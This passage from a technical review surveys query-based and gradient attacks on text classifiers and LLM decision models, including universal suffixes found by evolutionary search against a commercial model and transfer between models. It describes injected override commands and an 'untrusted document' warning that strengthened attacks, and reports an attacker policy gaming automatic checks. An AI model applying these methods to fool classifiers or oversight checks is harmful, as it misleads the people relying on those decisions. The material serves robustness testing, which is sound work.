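Adaptation helped greatly on fact checking and propaganda, where the texts are short. It made little difference on news articles, which often fill the whole 512-token window and so give the attacker about 10,000 possible actions at each step. An attacker limited to five replacements per attempt rarely succeeds on such a text during adaptation, so it has few successful sequences of edits to learn from.

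The query counts do not include the queries used for adaptation. For fact checking, the training set had 3,200 texts. If each replacement takes one query, 20 passes with five attempts per text require between 320,000 queries, when every first replacement works, and 1.6 million, when every attempt uses all five replacements. The adapted attacker used about 67 fewer queries per new text than the unadapted one, so adaptation would save queries overall only after roughly 4,800 to 24,000 new texts.

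Nobody relabeled the altered texts, but Przybyła and colleagues read 67 successful attacks on the propaganda classifier. They found many non-words, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically", which a hurried reader might not notice. They also found that the attacker often replaced emotive words with bland ones, such as "aggressive" with "own". When the task is to spot propaganda techniques, loaded language may be what makes the original label correct, so some of the changed decisions could be right.

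### RL-ATTACK step by step

Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK trains a much smaller part of the attacker, about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. It starts with a complete BERT model and freezes the encoder, which turns each position in the text into a list of 768 numbers. A trainable layer transforms that list into a new list of the same length. The attacker then scores each of BERT's 30,522 tokens by comparing the new list with the token's embedding, which also stays frozen, and adding a trainable number for that token.

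In training, the attacker picks three positions at random in the premise and hypothesis, draws a replacement for each from the policy, and sends the altered pair to the target. Because it draws the replacements independently, the log-probability in the policy-gradient update is a sum over the set $S$ of changed positions:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x'\mid x) = \sum_{j\in S}\log \pi_\theta(t'_j\mid x).$$

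Here $t'_j$ is the new token at position $j$. All three replacements receive the same reward, but over many texts the useful ones should be reinforced more because they appear in successful samples more often.

For a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = \alpha\,\big[C(x)-C(x')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x'),$$

where $C$ is the target's confidence in the correct label and sim is the cosine similarity of the two texts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7, and an edit lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.40 while keeping a similarity of 0.9. The reward is 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.634. If the policy puts back the original tokens, the confidence does not fall and the similarity is 1, so the unchanged text earns 0.30. Because that reward is positive, training also gives the attacker some encouragement to do nothing.

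Attacking a new text takes four steps:

1. The attacker deletes each token in turn and records how much the target's confidence falls. If it drops from 0.92 to 0.55 without a certain word, that word has an influence of 0.37.
2. It selects the three most influential tokens.
3. For each of them, the policy proposes its 40 most likely replacements. The attacker tries them on the target and keeps those that lower the confidence most.
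4. It stops when the label changes or the queries run out.

Training affects only the proposals in the third step. The ranking and the greedy search work the same way with an untrained BERT, which would propose words that normally fit the gap. That helps explain why the untrained version is already a strong attack. The table gives post-attack accuracy and the average number of queries on SNLI and on the two MNLI test sets, matched (the same kinds of text as the training data) and mismatched (other kinds).

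| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.03%, 13 queries | 0.90%, 15 queries | 0.80%, 16 queries |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.73%, 18 queries | 3.00%, 14 queries | 2.10%, 32 queries |
| TextFooler | 4.00%, 60 queries | 9.60%, 78 queries | 8.3%, 86 queries |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73%, 16 queries | 7.90%, 19 queries | 7.00%, 24 queries |
| Four hard-label attacks | 1.30%, 1,000 queries | 2.90%, 1,000 queries | 1.70%, 1,000 queries |

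Training lowered the target's accuracy on all three test sets, by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The trained attack needed fewer queries on two of them and one more query on the third. Chen and colleagues leave training queries out of the count because they train on their own machines, against models that take little compute to run. The reward compares the target's confidence before and after the edit, so each training text needs two queries unless the tester has stored the first answer.

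The other baselines worked under different rules. TextFooler filters its substitutes for meaning and grammar. RL-ATTACK has no grammar rule, and in the NLI tests it had no rule about meaning either, because the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives similarity no weight. Its altered texts still had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.73, higher than TextFooler's 0.45 to 0.58, probably because the attacker may change only three tokens. Setting the weight to zero also makes the reported similarity scores a better measure, since the policy was not trained to raise them.

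Changing three tokens, or even one, can change the correct answer in NLI. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails the hypothesis "A man is playing music". Replacing "music" with "piano" keeps the topic the same, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis, so a classifier that stops answering Entailment is correct. Chen's group did not have people relabel the altered pairs. A post-attack accuracy of 2% therefore measures how often the classifier kept its original answer, and the share of real errors could be much lower than 98%.

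There was also little evidence for the choice of $\alpha$. The researchers compared 99 settings, combining three forms of the reward, 11 values of $\alpha$ and three limits on the number of edits. They used generative models instead of NLI, with 50 development texts. Post-attack accuracy ranged from 64% to 80%, and no form of reward, weight or limit was consistently better. Each text accounts for two percentage points of accuracy, so small advantages would be hard to detect. But the values of $\alpha$ included zero, where the reward depends only on similarity and not on the target's answers. If that setting did about as well as the others, the target's answers contributed little to the attack in that experiment.

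In the final tests on three generative models, the trained attacker did better than the untrained one in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 19.5 percentage points.

### Rewards that do not enforce their constraints

Giving similarity some weight would not have ensured that edits preserved meaning. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7 and a second edit ruins the hypothesis, lowering confidence to 0.05 and similarity to 0.2. Its reward is 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.669, more than the 0.634 for the careful edit. In a weighted sum, a large enough drop in confidence can outweigh any loss of meaning, as it did with Wong's jargon.

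Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, made the constraints a condition of any reward. If $V$ is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, their reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}\min(c,\,kV) & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and every constraint holds,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $k$ sets the scale, and $c$ is an upper limit that keeps a few very successful texts from dominating training. The ruined hypothesis now gets no reward, and neither does an unchanged text.

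The policy is a paraphrasing model that rewrites short film reviews and financial news. Each rewrite must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. A second model must assign a probability below 0.2 that the rewrite contradicts the original, and a third must assign a probability above 0.5 that it is acceptable English. Strict conditions make rewards rare, so it helps that the model can already paraphrase. The researchers also subtract the average reward of 48 rewrites of the same text from each rewrite's reward. A rewrite that breaks a rule then scores below zero whenever others succeed, and training makes it less likely. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original paraphraser.

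At test time, the policy writes 48 versions of each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one of them meets the constraints and changes the label. Training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news, with the 48 versions chosen the same way before and after training. These are the best of three runs, and results varied a lot between runs. The paper's text gives lower figures for the trained policy, 61.9% and 82.0%, which conflict with its tables. Under the same constraints, TextFooler reached 67.7% and 50.9% with a similar number of queries. The strongest search without learning reached 93.9% and 91.2%, but used about 1,000 queries per text.

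Roth's group then checked a small sample of the financial news by hand. The correct label had stayed the same in 59% of the trained policy's successes, 50% of those from the strongest competing search, and all of those from the untrained paraphraser. So training made the attack succeed far more often, but partly by finding texts that passed all the automatic checks even though the correct label had changed. Multiplying 88.1% by 59% would understate the real success rate, because the policy found about 28 successful versions of each text on average and only one needs to keep the correct label.

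The researchers report that during training the policy cut sentences short, padded them with "and and and", shuffled phrases, inserted phone numbers, switched a word into French and added double negatives. In one case it deleted "fails to" from a review complaining that a film "fails to hit" its mark. The researchers added rules against writing very short sentences and against softening a verdict with a word such as "nonetheless" at the start or end, because the policy did both so often. They found these rules by trial and error and did not restrict most of the other tricks.

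A constraint can also suit one task and fail on another. Roth and colleagues later attacked a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for. Their policy changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", and they count this as keeping the meaning. But the first question asks for a place and the second asks for a method, so the correct label has probably changed. The classifier answered Abbreviation, which is wrong for both questions. If it had answered Description, the right label for the new question, a tester who compared its answer only with the old label would have counted that as an error too.

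Every automatic check in such a reward is a model that can be wrong, and training will push the policy towards texts that the check misjudges. Stricter thresholds reduce the number of attacks that exploit these errors but don't eliminate them. A tester can measure how many remain by keeping one good check, such as a second contradiction model or a panel of annotators, out of the reward and applying it only to the finished attacks.

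## Other ways to search with queries alone

Generators and editing policies store what they learn about the target in a network's weights, and training that network takes many queries. A tester can instead use an evolutionary search, which trains no network and computes no gradients. It randomly changes texts in a pool of candidates and uses the target's outputs to decide which ones to keep.

### How an evolutionary search works

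The search starts from a pool of one or more texts. In each round, or generation, it copies some of them and makes small random changes (mutations) to the copies, such as replacing, inserting or deleting a word. Some searches also join part of one text to part of another (crossover). To find a universal attack, the search scores each new candidate by adding it to every input in a batch and averaging the target's probability for the wrong answer. The best candidates, old and new, form the next pool.

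In this invented example, the pool holds two suffixes, and each has produced one mutated copy.

| Candidate | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Suffix B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| A with one word replaced | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B with one word deleted | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Both copies replace their parents. The copy of B changes the answer on document 1, but it ranks below the copy of A because it has almost no effect on the other two documents. With hard-label access, the copy of B would rank higher, because it flips one answer out of three and the copy of A flips none. The copy of A would then score zero, the same as both parents, although it is the more promising universal attack.

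Before accepting the top candidate, the search queries it again, in case it owes its place to a lucky score.

### Universal editing rules

Query-only searches can also produce rules for altering text. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used translation models to paraphrase inputs until the target model's answer changed, then generalised the changes into replacement rules. One rule changed "color" to "colour" in questions about images and turned 2.2% of a model's correct answers into errors. The other rules they list had effects of about 1% to 4%.

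People could easily check the rules. Experts accepted, on average, 8.7 of 20 rules for image questions and 17.3 of 20 for sentiment as preserving meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. On inputs rewritten with those rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

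*Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* describes an early evolutionary search for universal rules, each a sequence of 5, 10 or 30 spelling edits. Each edit applies to a particular pair of letters in a word and swaps them, deletes the second or inserts a third letter after them. For example, inserting "a" after "il" turns "film" into "filam". The program works through the sequence, makes each edit whose letters occur in the text, and stops after five changes.

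The search is coevolutionary, meaning its pool contains individual edits rather than whole rules. In each generation, it assembles many rules from randomly chosen edits and applies them to sentences from film reviews. It scores each edit on how often the rules that included it changed the classifier's answer, and separately on how often the edit matched letters in the text and changed them. It then replaces the worst 20% on each score with new random edits. Scoring edits across many rules is a simple way to assign credit, since a useless edit may land in a good rule once but is unlikely to do so every time.

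After 100 generations, the best rule changed the classifier's answer on 38.67% of sentences. A random search, which assembled rules the same way but without selecting the better edits, changed it on 9.29%. A new search against a second network exceeded 20%. The paper describes no held-out sentences, so the researchers may have chosen the best rule on the sentences they used to test it, which would inflate the 38.67%. The random search would have had the same advantage, so the gap between the two methods is better evidence than either figure.

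Many genetic searches on text produce nothing reusable. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (Mathai, Khare and colleagues, 2020) describes one that needs a new search for every input. It succeeded on an average of 65.67% of inputs from one sentiment dataset and 36.45% from another. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) instead uses a genetic algorithm to pick a few models to attack together, so that the resulting word-replacement rules also work on models the attacker cannot query.

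### Searching for one suffix against Jev

Liu and colleagues' study of Jev shows in much more detail what evolutionary search can find. Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds, so a language model would take longer to write candidates than Jev takes to score them. Liu and colleagues therefore create candidates by editing words, which takes almost no time.

The pool holds 16 suffixes. Each generation adds 64 new ones, and higher-ranked suffixes are more likely to be parents. A new suffix differs from its parent by one to three edits, plus one more for every ten generations without improvement. The edits replace, insert, delete, swap or copy words, insert random characters, or combine two suffixes.

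The score is Jev's average probability for the wrong answer across ten search documents, minus 0.0025 for each token in the suffix. A 12-token suffix with an average of 0.46 scores 0.43, so it ranks above a 28-token suffix with an average of 0.48, which scores 0.41. Any suffix with an average above 0.5 ranks above every suffix with an average below 0.5.

When a suffix first passes 0.5, the search scores it three more times and accepts it if at least two of these scores also pass. This guards against noise, because identical requests about an attacked email gave probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. The search then tries deleting each word, from right to left, keeps every deletion that leaves the attack working, and repeats the confirmation on the shortened suffix.

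Liu's group ran this search once on each of nine classification datasets, with a budget of 5,000 candidates. For comparison, they ran a separate search of up to 2,000 queries on each of 20 other documents per dataset. Every task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patent is about chemistry or metallurgy, and the attack always tried to turn a correct yes into a no.

| Dataset | Average tokens per document | Success of separate searches | Success of universal suffix, held-out documents | Candidates used in universal search |
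|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions (TREC) | 15 | 65% | 57% | 2,003 |
| News (AG News) | 50 | 30% | 10% | 5,000 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 66 | 5% | 63% | 3,217 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 86 | 45% | 33% | 3,745 |
| Patent abstracts | 109 | 30% | 67% | 3,477 |
| arXiv abstracts | 261 | 40% | 10% | 5,000 |
| Online forums (20 Newsgroups) | 283 | 55% | 42% | 2,969 |
| Court decisions | 2,163 | 15% | 57% | 3,034 |
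| Full arXiv papers | 2,831 | 5% | 50% | 4,782 |

In total, the universal suffixes changed the answer on 114 of 264 held-out documents (43%). Neutral text changed none, and neither did the hand-written text that all nine searches started from. The separate searches succeeded on 58 of 180 documents (32%).

A suffix found on other documents can beat a separate search on the document itself only when queries are limited, because with unlimited queries the separate search could find the same suffix. On DBpedia, the separate searches succeeded on only one document in 20 while the universal suffix worked on 19 of 30, so the separate searches must have missed attacks that exist. Each separate search could try only 2,000 candidates, and most of the successes came after the first 1,000, so a larger budget would probably have helped. The universal search also averaged each candidate's score over ten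 documents, which removed much of the noise.

Most attacked decisions ended up close to the borderline. With the suffix attached, the average probability of the wrong answer on held-out documents was between 0.36 and 0.55 on every dataset, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 without it. This is partly because the search stops soon after its average passes 0.5. An application that sent uncertain answers to a person would catch many of these errors, but an attacker could respond by searching longer.

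### What the search costs

At ten queries per candidate, the universal search has a limit of about 50,000 queries, the same number as 25 separate searches of 2,000 queries each. Jev's interface reached 65,000 queries an hour in the email tests. At that rate, 50,000 queries would take about 46 minutes.

Seven of the nine universal searches stopped early. The nine cost $27 in total, or $3 each, and the 180 separate searches cost $25, or about 14 cents each. A universal attack needs no new search for each further document, so it becomes cheaper once an attacker has about 22 documents to attack (3.00/0.139).

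These figures exclude the 28 preliminary searches that Liu and colleagues ran on single emails, which took 47,183 queries. They then used the most successful starting text from those searches for all nine datasets. A tester starting from nothing should expect to pay for this stage too, although it cost only $2.48 here.

The nine universal searches used roughly 330,000 queries in total, while adapting the XARELLO editing policy to a single fact-checking classifier took at least 320,000. The targets and permitted edits were too different to rank the two methods, but evolution does not need an unusually large number of queries.

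### Using a suffix on another task

An attack on an ordinary classifier is useful only for the one task that classifier performs. Jev performs whatever task the developer's question describes, and many applications can share the same model, so an attack found on one task might work on others. To test this, Liu and colleagues tried the suffix from each of the nine datasets on 20 held-out documents from each of the other eight, without further search, for a total of 72 pairs of a suffix and a new task.

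On average, the suffixes changed 18% of answers. The strongest one, found on full arXiv papers, changed between 90% and 100% of answers on five other datasets and 45% on court decisions. Without its eight pairs, the average for the remaining 64 would be at most about 13%. Most suffixes worked poorly on other datasets, and an attacker who found only one would have needed some luck for it to be the strongest.

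The suffix from full papers also worked on at least 90% of the documents tested from both the news and arXiv abstract datasets, where the suffixes found there worked on only 10% of held-out documents. The low rates in the table above therefore reflect searches that failed to find a good attack within 5,000 candidates, rather than robustness in Jev. A tester who gets a low success rate from one search should try suffixes from other tasks before concluding that the model is safe, which takes only a few queries per document.

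All nine tasks used the same answer format and the same wrong answer, and all nine searches began from the same text. The experiment shows transfer between subjects, but not whether a suffix would carry over to a question with, say, six possible answers.

### Why commands failed

Before running their search, Liu and colleagues tried the kind of injected text that often works on chatbots, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and give a particular answer. It changed no correct answer in 10,240 comparisons on emails or in 1,320 on the nine datasets. (The email comparisons reused the same emails many times, so they are less independent than the number suggests.)

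Commands were also poor starting points for the search. On the same emails, one of eight searches that began with a command succeeded, compared with four of eight that began with a claim that somebody had already settled the answer. Three of those four turned the claim into something like a question about the answer. Most of the nine universal suffixes have a similar form, and none is a command. But they started from text that already had that form, so this is weak evidence that evolution favours it.

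In a small test on three emails, starting with text of the right form and changing it at random, without feedback, never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 7%. Evolutionary search changed the answer on one email and raised that probability to 48% on the other two. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best text so far, also changed the answer on one email but reached only about 25% on the others. Three emails are too few to show that evolutionary search is better than hill climbing, but both did far better than the search without feedback.

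To see what made the suffixes work, Liu and colleagues altered them and retested them on the held-out documents. In this test, the original suffixes worked on 46% of documents. Replacing the word for the wrong answer with its opposite reduced this to 3%. Deleting another word, which does not express a request, reduced it to 4%. When the researchers shuffled the words, no suffix worked. They conclude that Jev responds to particular words in a particular order rather than following the suffix as an instruction.

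The shuffling result is weak support for this, because shuffling would ruin an instruction too. A stronger test added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any request in it for a particular answer. If Jev were following instructions in the suffix, the warning should have reduced the errors, but they rose from 122 to 155 out of 264.

The warning cut errors from 42 to 7 on four datasets, but on the other five, the suffix now worked on nearly every document. The warning contained some of the words that made those suffixes effective, and on three datasets it could substitute for a word that the researchers had deleted. Developers who add such a warning should therefore test it against attacks found by search, since its wording can strengthen an attack.

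Jev can also treat the same yes-or-no question as a choice between two named options. On the five datasets where the warning backfired, the suffixes changed none of the 150 answers in this second format. An instruction in the document should have affected both formats, so this result also favours the word-pattern explanation. On the other four datasets, however, the suffixes changed between 13% and 46% of the answers in the second format. On the short questions, a suffix found using the second format worked on 83% of documents in that format and 80% in the first.

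Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also found that commands rarely worked. Their paper, *JevBreak*, tested seven decision models, which choose from fixed answers as Jev does. A plain command worked on only 1.2% to 2.1% of attempts against two versions of Jev and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. A search guided by the returned probabilities, run separately for each document and each wrong answer, worked on 36.6% of attempts against the version of Jev that Liu's group had used and 88.2% against gpt-6-luna. Testing only commands would have made all three models look nearly immune. In the search, the added text could include words about the subject, which Liu and colleagues had banned, and could even copy the full definition of the desired answer.

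### How far the Jev results reach

Liu and colleagues attacked one version of one commercial model. Birur and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, found that the next version of Jev was somewhat more robust, with attacks succeeding 31.6% of the time. Among attacks on decisions that both versions had originally got right, 107 worked only on the older version and 57 only on the newer one. Birur and colleagues did not test universal suffixes, so nobody has shown whether the suffixes found on the older version still work on the newer one.

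Some evidence suggests that other decision models share Jev's weaknesses. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, found that altered texts built with Jev also caused errors in models that were not used to select them. Checking whether the correct answer had stayed the same substantially reduced the measured success rate. Liu and colleagues relied on their ban on subject words to keep the correct answer the same and did not have people relabel the documents.

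The held-out sets were small. For the short questions, 17 successes out of 30 give a 95% interval of 37% to 75%. The paper's interval for the overall 43% is 37% to 49%, but this calculation assumes the 264 documents are independent, when they share only nine suffixes. Using the nine datasets' success rates as the sample gives an interval of about 27% to 60%. The researchers ran only one universal search per dataset, so we do not know how much the results vary between runs.

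All these searches used the model's probabilities. Without them, the nine searches against Jev would have started with no signal, because their starting text changed no answers. In Birur's tests, success against the older Jev fell from 62% to 26% when the model was almost certain of its answer and rounding hid the probability of the wrong one, while success against gpt-6-luna hardly changed. Part of the drop on Jev may have occurred because very confident decisions are harder to change. Neither group ran its search with labels alone. They also didn't train a generator against Jev with the same budget, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would have found stronger suffixes.

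## Choosing between reinforcement learning and gradients

Suppose only one token in 10,000 makes a classifier err. A tester who draws tokens at random and sees only the classifier's answers needs 10,000 queries on average to find it, or about 5,000 without repeats. A tester who has the weights can approximately rank all 10,000 tokens by running the classifier forward and backward once, which takes roughly the computation of three queries.

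If the classifier errs only when two particular tokens appear together in a fixed order, there are 100 million pairs to sample from. That many queries would take about 64 days at 65,000 an hour, the rate Jev's interface reached. Gradients are less reliable here too, because the first-order estimate for each position assumes that the other token stays the same. If neither token has an effect alone, both may rank low.

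### What narrows the gap

Access to probabilities helps when each token has some effect alone. Suppose the first token lowers the probability of the correct label from 95% to 80%. The tester can keep it and search for the second, so finding both takes about 20,000 random queries instead of 100 million. With hard-label access, the answer changes only when both tokens are present, so the tester has to sample pairs.

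Human text helps by making sensible combinations of tokens more likely. A generator that has learned from human text might write the first token of a pair 2% of the time and follow it with the second 5% of the time, so the pair would appear about once in 1,000 samples. The hyphenated name in the best attack by Guo and colleagues probably came from their human-written hypotheses, since random sampling would almost never have produced it. But human text hinders the search when the attack is a string that nobody writes. A generator that imitates film reviews would probably produce "tapping fiennes" even less often than uniform sampling would.

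A pretrained generator already encodes this knowledge and can fit its proposals to the surrounding text. For example, RL-ATTACK tries only BERT's 40 most likely tokens at each position, out of 30,522. However, preliminary experiments by Guo and colleagues suggested that pretrained generators are harder to fine-tune with soft Q-learning, perhaps because their logits were not trained as Q-values.

### A gradient attack that learns a distribution

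*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), presents the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). (Chuan Guo led this work, and Han Guo led the work on soft Q-learning.) GBDA is the gradient method most like a trained generator because it learns probabilities from which the tester can draw many attacks. It attacks one text at a time, so it is not universal.

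GBDA keeps a table of logits $\Theta$ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the tester draws a token for each position independently. At the start, the original token has a logit of 12 or 15 and every other token has 0, so with BERT's vocabulary the original token has a probability of 84% or 99%.

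Drawing a token blocks the gradient, because a slight change in a logit usually leaves the drawn token the same and occasionally swaps it for another. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the draw with a mixture of tokens:

$$\tilde\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,u}+g_{i,u})/T\big)}.$$

Here $\tilde\pi_{i,v}$ is the share of token $v$ at position $i$, $g_{i,v}$ is random noise and $T$ is the temperature. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution because picking the token with the largest noisy logit is then the same as sampling from the original probabilities. The formula is a smooth approximation of that pick.

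Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 2 and 0, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.9. The noisy logits are 2.1 and 0.9, so a real draw would give A. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 77% A and 23% B. At 0.5 it is 92% A, and at 0.1 it is almost entirely A. The target receives the average of the two embeddings, weighted by these percentages, as in Soor and colleagues' suffix attack, and the gradient passes back through that average to the logits.

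The full objective also covers fluency and similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R(x,\tilde\pi))\,\big].$$

The first term, $\ell$, falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a chosen margin, so widening the gap further does not reduce it. NLL, the negative log-likelihood under a language model, favours predictable text. The similarity $R$ is BERTScore. It matches each token of the original text $x$ with the most similar token in the altered text, using context-dependent vectors, and gives rare words more weight. $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ set the weights of the last two terms.

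Both terms have gradients, so each step adjusts the whole table towards fluent and similar text as well as towards an error. The language model has to share the target's tokenizer, and Chuan Guo's group had to train such a model for BERT. GBDA takes 100 training steps with 10 samples each, then draws up to 100 real texts, stopping when one fools the target. The whole attack takes about 20 seconds per text.

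On four datasets of news, reviews and encyclopedia entries, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 93–99% to 2.5–7.1%. The average similarity to the original texts was 0.80 to 0.92, but even a similar text can need a different label. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* shows a successful attack that changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a hypothesis about pesticide limits. This removes a negation, so the classifier's switch from Contradiction to Entailment may be right.

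### Two estimates of the same gradient

Policy gradient and the Gumbel-softmax relaxation can train the same table of logits. For a single position, suppose policy gradient draws token $w$ and receives reward $r$. It then changes the logit of each token $v$ in proportion to

$$r\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=w] - \pi_v\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=w]$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for all others. The relaxation changes it in proportion to

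$$-\frac{1}{T}\,\tilde\pi_v\,(e_v-\bar e)\cdot \nabla_{\bar e}\ell,$$

where $\bar e$ is the mixture's embedding. Apart from the factor $\tilde\pi_v/T$ and the minus sign, this is the first-order estimate from the trigger search, with the mixture in place of the current token. One backward pass therefore adjusts every token according to its own estimated effect. Policy gradient moves the drawn token one way and all the others the opposite way, whether or not they would have worked.

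Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from samples, and the estimate is very noisy when success is rare. Suppose 10,000 tokens are equally likely at first, and one earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The true gradient for the useful token's logit is about 0.0001. A single sample gives an estimate of about 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.01, 100 times the true gradient. The tester has to average 10,000 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

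But policy gradient is correct on average, while the relaxation can be wrong however many samples the tester draws, because it evaluates the target on mixtures of tokens that no text can produce. Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings of −1 and 1, and the loss is the square of the embedding. Each token has a loss of 1, but an equal mixture of them has an embedding of 0 and a loss of 0. Policy gradient would send only the real tokens to the target, so it would find no difference between them.

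Lowering the temperature brings mixtures closer to real tokens but makes the gradient noisier. Soor and colleagues lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9, so their method relied on the logits growing far enough apart that the final rounding to real tokens would change little. GBDA addresses this mismatch by testing samples of real tokens at the end.

If the list of permitted replacements is short, a tester can try them all on the target and avoid both the noise and the mixtures. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) trains a network on a whole dataset to choose edits, normally using the target's gradients. Its black-box version averages the target's output over every candidate word at a chosen position. With 40 candidates, this takes 40 queries per position.

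Policy gradient and soft Q-learning also work where no gradient exists. In Han Guo's experiment with topic prompts, a language model wrote sentences from each prompt and a classifier scored them. Gradients cannot pass through the written sentences, even if the tester has both models' weights.

### A direct comparison

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with gradient search on the same target. It trains a table of logits with PPO, using the three small language models and five tasks from Soor's study. On Qwen2-1.5B, the four-token PPO suffix lowered accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Wallace's trigger search lowered it by 13 points, and AutoPrompt, another gradient method, lowered it by 4.

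Reinforcement learning's advantage over Wallace's search comes mostly from one task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Without that task, reinforcement learning lowers accuracy by an average of 12.8 points and Wallace's search by 11.5. Accuracy on the paraphrase task fell by exactly 46 points in 13 of 27 combinations of suffix length, source model and target, which suggests that many of the suffixes made the models give the same answer every time. On physical reasoning, Wallace's search lowered accuracy by 16 points and reinforcement learning by 4.

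The researchers credit their reward, which subtracts the model's loss on the label when it sees no input. That correction is the same for every suffix, so it affects only how much each spelling of the label counts. The paper does not report the baselines' computing budgets or the variation between runs. It also leaves out the Gumbel-softmax suffix, which would have allowed the cleanest comparison of the two gradient estimates.

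Training used 200 batches of 32 prompts, which took at least 6,400 queries. The reward also included the suffix's likelihood under the target model. A tester who gets only label probabilities would have to compute that term with another language model.

### Finding the attack on another model

The third option is to search on a model the tester owns and send the result to the target. Chuan Guo's group trained GBDA on GPT-2, then sampled up to 1,000 texts per input and sent them to BERT until its label changed. This method doesn't need BERT's probabilities. The table gives BERT's accuracy and the average number of queries.

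| Dataset | No attack | GBDA with BERT's weights | GBDA transferred from GPT-2 | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8%, 107 queries | 10.6%, 213 queries |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6%, 43 queries | 5.1%, 273 queries |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5%, 116 queries | 11.4%, 454 queries |

The transferred attack did better on Yelp than the attack that used BERT's own weights, probably because it had ten times as many attempts and changed the texts more. Its altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the other attack. In general, allowing larger changes made the attacks transfer better.

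With 1,000 attempts, even weak transfer can produce a high success rate. If each text independently had a 1% chance of fooling the target, at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate per text was probably much higher, because if the average of 107 queries on AG News includes the failures, which used all 1,000 queries, the successes took about 16 on average.

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* measured what affects how well attacks transfer between 63 classifiers. As a baseline, the researchers trained two copies of each model from different random starting points and measured how many successful attacks on one copy also fooled the other. They then changed one feature at a time. With a greedy synonym attack on news items, changing the tokenization (by character, part of a word or whole word) lowered transfer by 28.6 points.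 Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, the word embeddings by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6.

The order was the same on film reviews and with a genetic attack, but under the genetic attack no feature made a difference of more than 5 points. A tester building a surrogate should therefore match the target's tokenizer first, if possible. Jev's users can't access its tokenizer, so a tester would need to try several.

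Transfer also depended on direction. Attacks found on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while attacks found on LSTMs fooled BERT-type models 19.0% of the time. The difference arose mainly because BERT-type models were harder to fool. Searching on them was not unusually effective, since attacks found on other LSTMs fooled LSTMs more often (44.8%).

The same study attacked several models together and turned the results into word-replacement rules. The rules changed 69.0% of decisions on news items without any queries, while the greedy attack changed 69.1% with 176 queries per text. Against BERT on film reviews, the rules changed 58.3% and the greedy attack 78.5%. On SNLI, the rules changed 68–74% of decisions by three models that weren't used to find them, and TextFooler changed 68–76% with about 24 queries per text. These rules could replace up to 30% of the words, so some of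 the changed decisions may be right for the altered text.

Fixed triggers also transfer to other models. The natural phrases that Song and colleagues found on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14 to 51 points, and that of an LSTM trained on a different set of film reviews by 18 to 34 points.

### Transfer between newer models

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* reports results for newer but still small models. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across the paper's five tasks with ten-token suffixes.

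| Suffix found on | Tested on Qwen2-1.5B | Tested on Phi-1.5 | Tested on TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
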